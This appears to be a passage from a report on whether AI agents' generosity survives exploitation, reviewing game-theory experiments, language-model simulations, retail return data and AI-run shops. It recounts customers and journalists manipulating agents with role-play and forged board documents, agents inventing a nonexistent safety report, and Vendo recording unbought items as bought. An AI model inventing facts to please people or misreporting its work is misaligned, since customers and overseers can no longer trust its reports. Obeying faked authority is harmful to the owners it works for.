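The effect of repetition is the hardest to judge because the findings conflict. Karpus and colleagues found a penalty for machines in one-shot games and Anwar and Georgalos found none in open-ended ones, which suggests that repetition protects machines. But Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found the opposite when they compared one-shot and repeated games directly. Their repeated games had a known end, which weakens the threat of retaliation in the last rounds, but this alone doesn't explain why people treated the agent worse than a human. In open-ended games against learning algorithms, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that the theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when the algorithm maximised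 its own profit, so people may calculate more when they see their partner as a calculating machine.

Two other experiments varied what people believed about their partners. In *Experimental Exploration* (2025), 30 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with language-model agents that were described as humans, rule-based AI or language models, and cooperation varied with the description. But *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) found no significant difference in cooperation when it labelled members of mixed groups as human or AI. Its participants mainly followed the behaviour of the rest of their group. Defecting in a mixed group also hurts its human members, which may discourage people from exploiting the machine.

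The American participants played before 2021, against a simple program that couldn't talk, while the British students played in 2026, when many people were used to chatbots. Nobody has repeated the American Trust game with a current model, so it isn't known whether people still feel as little guilt toward an AI that can hold a conversation.

The Trust game also resembles refunds more closely than the repeated games do. The shop moves first by paying on trust, and the customer then decides whether to be honest. But customers usually start talking to a refund agent after deciding whether to lie, while in the British experiment the chat came before the first decision. To get the same benefit, a shop would probably have to explain at the time the customer buys the cup how it treats honest and false claims.

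## Simulations with language-model agents and mixed populations

GPT-5.2 began nearly every game in the British experiment by cooperating. Researchers can also have language models play thousands of games against each other to see how generous they are and what happens when new agents learn from the most successful ones.

### How generous models are by default

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had five small open models play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They called the options blue and yellow so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. The table compares three of the models with people who had played the game in an earlier experiment.

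| | Cooperation with the same partner | Cooperation with changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% |
| Phi | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed. Among the five models, Gemma's cooperation rate fell the most, by 5 points, and two models cooperated more. These models did not adjust sensibly to the chance of meeting again, which would lose them points if they dealt with people. An agent that always cooperated with the people in the last column would earn about 0.86 points per round, compared with about 1.86 for one that always defected.

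The experiment is a weak test of forgiveness, because Qwen's 300 points were possible only if its partner never defected. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small open models against extortionate and generous programs like those Hilbe and colleagues used with people in 2014. The people cooperated 34 percentage points more with the generous programs. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, cooperated an average of 29 percentage points more with them. The two ordinary chat models cooperated almost equally with both kinds of program. One of them, Llama 3.1, cooperated 28 percentage points more often after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

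Jung and colleagues also added a reminder that the best move in a single round may not earn the most over the whole game. The reminder raised the difference from 53 to 80 points for the reasoning model Qwen3 but did not help a chat model. A principal may therefore be able to make some agents more reciprocal by adding a sentence to their instructions. All these models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest.

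### Gossip among self-interested agents

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise their own long-term payoff in a donation game where no pair met twice. In one version, only the two players knew whether the donor had helped, so donors gained nothing by helping. In the other, the recipient sent everyone a message praising or criticising the donor. Helping can then be an equilibrium if the weight players give to the next round is at least c/b.

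| | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Four reasoning models | 0% | 69–100% |
| Four chat models | 0–36% | 60–99% |

The reasoning models cooperated more when future payoffs counted for more, and they mostly refused to help, even with gossip, when the game had a known last round. Some chat models kept helping in such games. An agent that reasons well about its own payoff might therefore be stingy from the start, even without having met an exploiter, if it expects nobody to hear about its conduct.

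Gossip also gave the agents some protection. They helped a persistent defector less as reports about it accumulated. When two defectors praised each other and falsely accused the rest, most models still earned more than the defectors. But cooperation fell sharply when the agents could send only a 1 or a 0 and had no agreed meaning for either. A shared record of refund claims would similarly need clearly defined entries.

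These results came from five runs per model, and two of the reasoning models varied a lot between runs. The agents also saw every message and had fixed names, whereas a user with a bad reputation can often open a new account.

### Selection among language-model agents

Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) was an early test of selection. Twelve agents took turns giving away a share of their resources, and each recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations.

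Cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it rose in several runs and then crashed. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two Claude runs. This resembles the invasion barrier in the mathematical models, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

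Some of the trend could come from the kind of strategy each model tends to write, rather than from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

Companies have since replaced all three models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer ones: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into computer code. Populations of 12 players then evolved until one of the three attitudes had taken over. Zúñiga Bolívar prompted each model in three ways and ran each of the 12 combinations of model and prompt 500 times under each set of conditions.

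| Starting population | Moves that went wrong | Aggressive wins expected by chance | Aggressive wins observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each attitude | none | 33% | 2–27% |
| 4 of each attitude | 10% | 33% | 14–40% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | none | 67% | 12–65% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% | 67% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggressive strategies won less often than expected by chance in every combination, even when they started as the majority. With both errors and an aggressive majority, they won about as often as expected by chance, so selection did little to favor cooperation. This fits the earlier findings that generous strategies survive only when error rates are tolerable and exploiters are few.

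How a principal prompts a model can also affect which strategies win. In balanced populations without errors, aggressive strategies written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 2% of runs. After the model had criticised and rewritten its strategies, the aggressive ones won 23%.

Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* (2026) repeated the test with models from four Chinese companies. With the simplest prompt, a balanced population and no errors, aggressive strategies won between 1% and 9% of runs. The companies differed more from one another than the Chinese average differed from the Western average. Neither paper shows whether selection favours forgiving strategies over strict ones, because the cooperative and neutral strategies mostly cooperated with each other and earned nearly the same payoffs.

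Other simulations have produced conflicting results. In *CoopEval* (2026), selection among competing models raised cooperative outcomes to between 90% and 100% when the games included mechanisms that support cooperation, such as contracts. But in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Zúñiga Bolívar reports that newer models made groups worse off in a simulation where users copied the model and instructions chosen by more successful users. The results may differ partly because that paper used group games, in which a player often can't withhold help from a defector without hurting everyone else.

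Language models start with habits learned from human writing. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied Q-learning algorithms, which have no such habits and learn only from rewards. With standard settings, pairs of these algorithms cooperated less than pairs of people in all 12 versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. But algorithms that experimented more cooperated more than people when both δ and the reward for cooperating were very high. Q-learning is much simpler than the training of a language model, but the comparison gives some support to the version of the drift argument in which training on payoffs gradually reduces an agent's initial generosity, especially where cooperation is risky.

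### Samaritan and discriminatory agents

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) simulates how AI agents might change people's behaviour toward each other. Simulated people and AI agents play one-off prisoner's dilemmas. "Samaritan" agents help everyone, while "discriminatory" agents help only people who are about to cooperate, and they always predict this correctly. From time to time, a person looks at a randomly chosen player, human or AI, and may copy that player's behaviour, but the AI agents never change theirs.

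A Samaritan gives people a cooperator to copy, but it helps defectors too, so a person still saves c by defecting. A discriminatory agent treats each person as that person treats it, so it never gives anyone a different behavior to copy, but it does make cooperation more profitable. If such agents make up a share α of a very large population, a cooperator earns αb − c more than a defector, so cooperators do better when α is above c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, that threshold is one third.

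Which kind of agent works better depends on the intensity of selection, β, which measures how strongly people favor more successful players when choosing whom to copy. At β = 0.1, a person has a 48% chance of copying a player who is one point worse off, almost as high as the chance of copying one who is better off. Samaritans then gradually convert people to cooperation, because people sometimes copy them and they never change their own strategy. At β = 5, the chance of copying a player who is one point worse off is less than 1%, so Samaritans convert almost nobody.

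The equations in the paper imply that Samaritans lead everyone to cooperate once their share of a very large population exceeds 1 − exp(−βc).

| Intensity of selection β | Share of Samaritans needed | Share of discriminatory agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 33% |

Samaritans need the smaller share when β is below about 0.4. Booker and colleagues call societies with a low β slow-moving and those with a high β fast-moving. In a later version of the work, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*, Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024) found more cooperation when people could recognise the AI agents and ignored how well those agents were doing. People could then follow a Samaritan's example without being put off by its losses.

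The case for Samaritans, agents that help unconditionally, depends on people copying them. Customers seem unlikely to copy a refund agent, since they have no refunds to grant. In the model by Pires and Santos, people never copied the agent, and its unconditional help made them less cooperative with each other under two of the four assessment rules.

Discriminatory agents have a different weakness: they rely on prediction, and no real agent predicts perfectly. If they recognised 80% of defectors and mistook 5% of cooperators for defectors, the share needed would rise from 33% to 44%. As in the model by Pires and Santos, both kinds of agent stay in the population however low their payoffs are.

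### Fairness when AI agents have fixed roles

People and AI agents often have different roles, as buyers and sellers do. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, modelled this with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a receiver either half or a tenth of a sum of money. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The model has 100 simulated people in each role, who copy only players in the same role.

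| AI agents added | Weak selection (β = 0.1) | Strong selection (β = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers who always offer half | one makes human proposers fair, but receivers only partly strict | no effect |
| Receivers who refuse less than half | one makes both groups fair | about 58 make both groups fair |
| Proposers who offer half only to receivers who would refuse less | one makes fairness in both groups more likely | about 8 make both groups fair |

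Generous proposers achieve little because they offer everyone half, so receivers have no reason to insist on it. Strict receivers make low offers unprofitable. Selective proposers reward receivers for being strict, but they need to know in advance what each one would accept.

A company would probably not want to copy the selective proposers openly. A refund agent that followed their rule would pay in full only to customers who were prepared to contest a lower offer, and would underpay everyone else. Customers might learn to insist on fair treatment, but they would lose money until they did. A strict receiver is a better example for an agent that shops for someone to follow, since it can refuse unfair offers without taking advantage of anyone.

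### Selection on cost or profit alone

Selection can also change behavior that nobody meant to reward or punish. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of 20 agents the same arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one whose instructions were a reworded copy of those given to one of the five most profitable survivors.

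In one market, agents paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, that they wrote. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt by round five. Average answer length fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although the market did not penalise correct answers. In another market, which fined agents for mistakes instead of charging for text, accuracy rose to 94%.

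The agents didn't know the rules of their market and got no feedback, so they can't have planned this. Short answers were cheaper but less accurate, so selecting for cheaper answers also made them less accurate. The experiment measured accuracy, not generosity, but something similar could happen in customer service. If a company kept the agents that cost least per conversation, it might end up with agents that dismiss complaints, because listening to a customer takes longer.

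In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, AI models run simulated vending-machine businesses and compete to make the most money. In a July 2026 run, the top earner ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. When a refund brings in no later sales, it only lowers the score, so selecting agents on profit favours those that don't pay refunds. This could happen even if every customer were honest, so the result is evidence about the scoring rather than about exploitation by customers.

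A simulated market includes only the consequences that its designers put in. If disappointed customers never leave, complain publicly or go to court, the simulation can't show whether stinginess would be profitable in a real shop. The shops that AI agents have run with real customers are a better source. Simulated people are limited in the same way. In the models with Samaritans, the modellers chose the copying rule and the value of β without measuring how people respond to AI agents.

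Gao and Raffo conclude that the language models they tested are not reliable substitutes for human participants. The models did not reproduce the drop in cooperation that occurs when partners change, which a company would need to predict before being generous to one-time customers. A company could make its own simulations more useful by first measuring how often real customers return after getting a refund and after being refused one.

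## Records from commerce and from AI agents at work

Shops have long accepted returns from strangers, some of them dishonest. Their records show how customers respond to generosity and what owners do when some people abuse it.

### Lenient returns and the people who abuse them

*The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined the results of 21 papers and found that lenient policies increase purchases more than returns. According to RetailWire, the increase in returns was still statistically significant. The effect also depended on what the shop was lenient about.

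| Kind of leniency | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Money | a full refund with no fee | more purchases |
| Effort | no forms to fill in | more purchases |
| Scope | accepting sale items | more returns |
| Time | 90 days instead of 30 | fewer returns |
| Exchange | cash instead of store credit | fewer returns |

One of the researchers suggests in destinationCRM's *Return Policies Affect Consumer Behavior* that customers with more time may grow attached to a product or forget to return it. An AI agent could therefore allow plenty of time and ask for little paperwork while staying strict about which items it takes back.

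Extra purchases don't always mean extra profit. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 orders and 100 returns, earns $5 on each order a customer keeps and loses $8 on each return. If a lenient return policy brings in 100 more orders, the shop's profit rises as long as total returns stay at 138 or below.

The usual figures on American returns come from the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025). The federation represents retailers and Happy Returns sells return services, so neither is neutral. They surveyed 358 professionals at large merchants, who expected customers to return 15.8% of sales in 2025, worth $849.9 billion. Merchants that track fraud estimated that 9% of returns were fraudulent, the rate used in the earlier examples. If those returns were of average value, they came to about 1.4% of sales.

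Other figures also come from companies that sell to retailers, and the figures don't agree. An Appriss Retail release on Business Wire puts total returns at $706 billion, which is $144 billion lower. Singsit (2026), in *ReBound Returns' analysis reveals £29m losses from retail returns fraud*, reports another company's count, which covers 11 months and includes returns that were only potentially fraudulent.

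Fortune (2014) reported that executives at 60 leading retailers put return fraud at about 5.5% of returns. The two surveys are too different to show that fraud has grown, but retailers have evidently kept accepting returns for more than a decade despite the fraud.

Shops have become less generous about return fees. In the 2025 survey, 72% of merchants said they had started charging for at least one type of return in the past year, up from 66% in 2024. When those that charged ranked their reasons, 40% put processing costs first or second, 40% shipping costs and 29% fraud. Rising handling costs therefore seem to be the main cause, and they would have made shops less generous even if every customer were honest.

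Fees are also a poor defence against exploiters, because honest customers pay them too. Of the merchants, 42% said fees had reduced fraud, 44% said fraud had increased, and 37% said they had lost customers. In a parallel survey of 2,006 people who had returned an online purchase, 57% said they had stopped shopping with a retailer because it started charging for returns. People may exaggerate in surveys, but retailers seem to feel some of this pressure. For the 2025 holidays, 35% planned to insist on intact tags and receipts, down from 43% a year earlier.

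Many of the exploiters are probably regular customers who cheat now and then. About a fifth of the shoppers surveyed admitted that in the past year they had sent back fewer items than they claimed, and a similar share admitted to returning a decoy in place of the real product. These shares are much higher than the 9% of returns that merchants consider fraudulent, as expected if people who cheat also make honest returns. If so, a shop that closed the account of everyone who had ever cheated would lose many profitable customers.

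The National Retail Federation and Happy Returns report that 85% of retailers already use AI to look for fraud. Only 45% of retailers called the tools effective, and 40% reported mixed results.

### What a good name is worth on eBay

Generosity that earns a company a good reputation lasts only if that reputation brings in money. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured how much it brought one seller. John Swanson, a co-author who sold vintage postcards, had an eBay score of more than 2,000, with one negative rating. He prepared matched pairs of postcard lots, and a random device decided which lot in each pair he would sell under his own name and which under one of seven new names with no history.

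Across 198 pairs, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under the new ones. Buyers were willing to pay the established seller about 8.1% more, though the data are compatible with a premium from zero to nearly 20%. Swanson gave all buyers the same service, so the difference came from what they could see of the seller's past.

This fits the theory that a lasting company can profit from a good record. However, buyers were rewarding the seller for describing goods accurately and sending them, not for forgiving people who cheat. The discount on the new names also resembles the dues that Friedman and Resnick predicted for newcomers.

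In a second experiment with 35 pairs, new sellers with one or two negative ratings did no worse than new sellers with none. The test was small, but it suggests a few complaints may do less damage than companies or customers expect.

Resnick and colleagues considered only sellers' reputations, because buyers' reputations mattered little on eBay. A seller could deal safely with a stranger by waiting for payment before shipping the item. Payment in advance also helped an AI shopkeeper.

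### Project Vend: a shop that couldn't say no

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had an AI agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payments. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked with customers through the office chat system. Nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic, and many immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave.

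Anthropic reported in June 2025 that customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and that other people then used those discounts to argue their own prices down. Claudius also gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% employee discount, given that 99% of the customers were employees. Claudius announced that it would get rid of discount codes but began offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

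Claudius was closer to an unconditional cooperator than to a GTFT player, because its concessions didn't depend on how a customer had behaved. It also had no proper system for tracking its dealings with each customer, so reciprocity would have been difficult.

Some of Claudius's losses had little to do with generosity. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from metal cubes that Claudius sold for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without doing any research. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. A more capable agent could have avoided these losses without refusing anyone a favour.

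Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. The company suggested stronger instructions and better customer records and, in the longer term, training that rewards sound business decisions. That training would directly test the drift argument, but the outcome would depend on whether the reward counted returning customers.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes similar behaviour at seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had used six different models and served more than 500 people. At most locations, users tried to fool the agents several times a day. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon's staff.

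In one promotion, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The promotion also included a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent eventually asked Andon for guidance and cancelled the promotion's orders. Another customer copied an Andon employee's chat profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but a person still had to approve each purchase, so no one placed the order.

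Andon found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped counter what it called a "constant flow of exploitative customer requests". Nearly all the deception it saw came from agents inventing things to please people, such as a safety inspection report that didn't exist. An agent this eager to please is bad for honest customers too, because they can't rely on its promises.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

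For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They rewrote its instructions and gave it customer records, better web search and an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid. It could also send payment links to collect the money before ordering. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive, set sales targets and decided requests to treat customers leniently.

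Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely stopped by the end of this phase. After Seymour Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic doesn't give the original numbers, so it isn't clear whether Claudius made fewer concessions overall. The table shows two invented cases that fit the reported changes.

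| Concession | Reported change | Few refunds at first | More refunds at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | down about 80% | 100 → 20 | 100 → 20 |
| Free items | halved | 20 → 10 | 20 → 10 |
| Refunds | tripled | 20 → 60 | 40 → 120 |
| Store credits | doubled | 20 → 40 | 20 → 40 |
| **All concessions** | not published | 160 → 130 | 180 → 190 |

Anthropic also doesn't say how much the concessions cost, or how many refunds went to people who had a good reason to ask. Refunding an order that never arrived isn't generosity, because the shop owes that money, and a shop that sells more will owe more refunds.

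The fall in discounts and gifts supports the drift argument. Customers exploited a generous agent, and the principal noticed and changed the agent to stop the exploitation. Anthropic and Andon could also read what customers wrote, so they saw losses that an ordinary shop would have missed.

Other results count against the argument. Seymour Cash, the shop's chief executive, refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many, and the shop still stopped losing money. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on Claudius's judgement.

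Anthropic gives more credit to procedures. Claudius now had to research a product's price and delivery time before making an offer, which tended to raise prices and lengthen waits. Payment in advance reduced the risk that a customer would order something unusual and never pay for it. Such measures limit what an exploiter can take, and the agent doesn't have to decide who is honest. However, honest customers also faced the higher prices and longer waits.

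The customers also changed, as employees grew tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic says this was largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggested name for the new chief executive. Claudius believed this, mistook the supposed vote on a name for a vote on who should get the job, and announced that the colleague had won it.

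The shop got new models, instructions, tools and managers while customers were losing interest, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic also didn't train a model specifically to run the shop, so Project Vend shows how designers responded to exploitation, but not what training on profits would have done.

### The newsroom test

Anthropic looked for new exploiters in late 2025 by letting journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions of Claudius. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described the three weeks in an article that To Vima republished.

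The first version of Claudius kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule requiring it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red.

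The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, refused price cuts for a while. A journalist then produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to these, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again.

The journalists won by faking authority, which would have worked even if the agents had not been forgiving. A GTFT player that believed the same documents would also have given everything away. Claudius needed a way to check who had the right to change its instructions. Lowering its forgiveness rate would have made it less pleasant to honest customers without protecting it from faked authority.

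The test also shows how much damage one successful exploiter can do. A customer who talks a human shopkeeper into a free drink costs the shop one drink, but when one journalist convinced Claudius to stop charging, all the others got free goods too, including those who had never tried to trick it.

The newsroom was an unusually hostile setting because the invited testers lacked the usual reasons to behave well. The journalists had nothing to lose if the business failed, and its collapse made a better story. Anthropic also told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use, and suggested that the long conversations may have made Claudius lose track of its goals.

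### Later AI-run shops

Agents seem to have become harder to fool since then, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that the office shop had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no profit figures and didn't mention discounts or refunds, so we can't tell whether the shop had become less generous.

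Before that interview, about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested another Andon agent, Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. One of them forged a letter on hotel stationery that named senior *Fortune* staff and told Vendo to treat a request as official. Vendo refused. A similar trick had worked on Claudius about six months earlier.

Vendo was less reliable with ordinary orders. When dozens of requests came in at once, it lost track of several and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. In the models, these would count as execution errors, and they affected people who had done nothing wrong. So an agent can become good at resisting exploiters and still give honest users reason to complain.

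In San Francisco, an agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop that sells clothes and home decor to the public. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes a customer who tried without success to bargain over a $75 hoodie and to find out how Luna set its prices. Most human shops wouldn't have haggled either, and one failed negotiation is little evidence of how Luna would treat someone with a faulty hoodie.

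The shop is also protected from the pressure that the drift argument relies on. An employee told Axios that the backers would cover its rent and running costs for three years so that the agent could learn without having to make a profit. Luna could stay in business throughout that time whether it remained generous or drove customers away by being stingy.

These shops are small, and many customers come because an AI runs the shop. A company's customer-service agent deals with far more people, most of whom just want their problem solved. Testing the drift argument on such an agent would require its company to publish what share of doubtful claims the agent paid each month, how many of the people it refused were honest, and how many customers came back. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs gives any of these figures in its accounts of the shops.

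### When the stronger agent wins and nobody notices

In these shops, people tried to take advantage of an agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) looked at what happens when both sides have agents and one agent is more capable. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each got $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated with each other for a week without consulting them. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

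Anthropic ran three other markets at the same time for comparison. In two of the four, every participant had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The table compares results for people with Opus and people with Haiku.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | Could easily be chance? |
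|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | about 2 more | no |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | no |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | no |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher | borderline |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | yes |

The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner roughly 12% or 13% per deal. That is more than the premium Swanson's reputation earned on eBay, though postcards and second-hand office items are different markets. In the clearest case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

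People hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model they had used, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of this was because they started with higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. If this held in other markets, a company would gain little by telling its agent to be tough, although Anthropic notes that other researchers have found that instructions do affect results.

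The participants were colleagues trading things they mostly wanted to get rid of, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market competitive. Even so, the result exposes a weakness in partner choice and reputation, two of the conditions that protect generosity. They reward a generous company only if people can tell when they have had a bad deal. If a customer's agent accepted half the refund that a stronger agent would have won, the customer might still be satisfied, and would then have no reason to complain or shop elsewhere.
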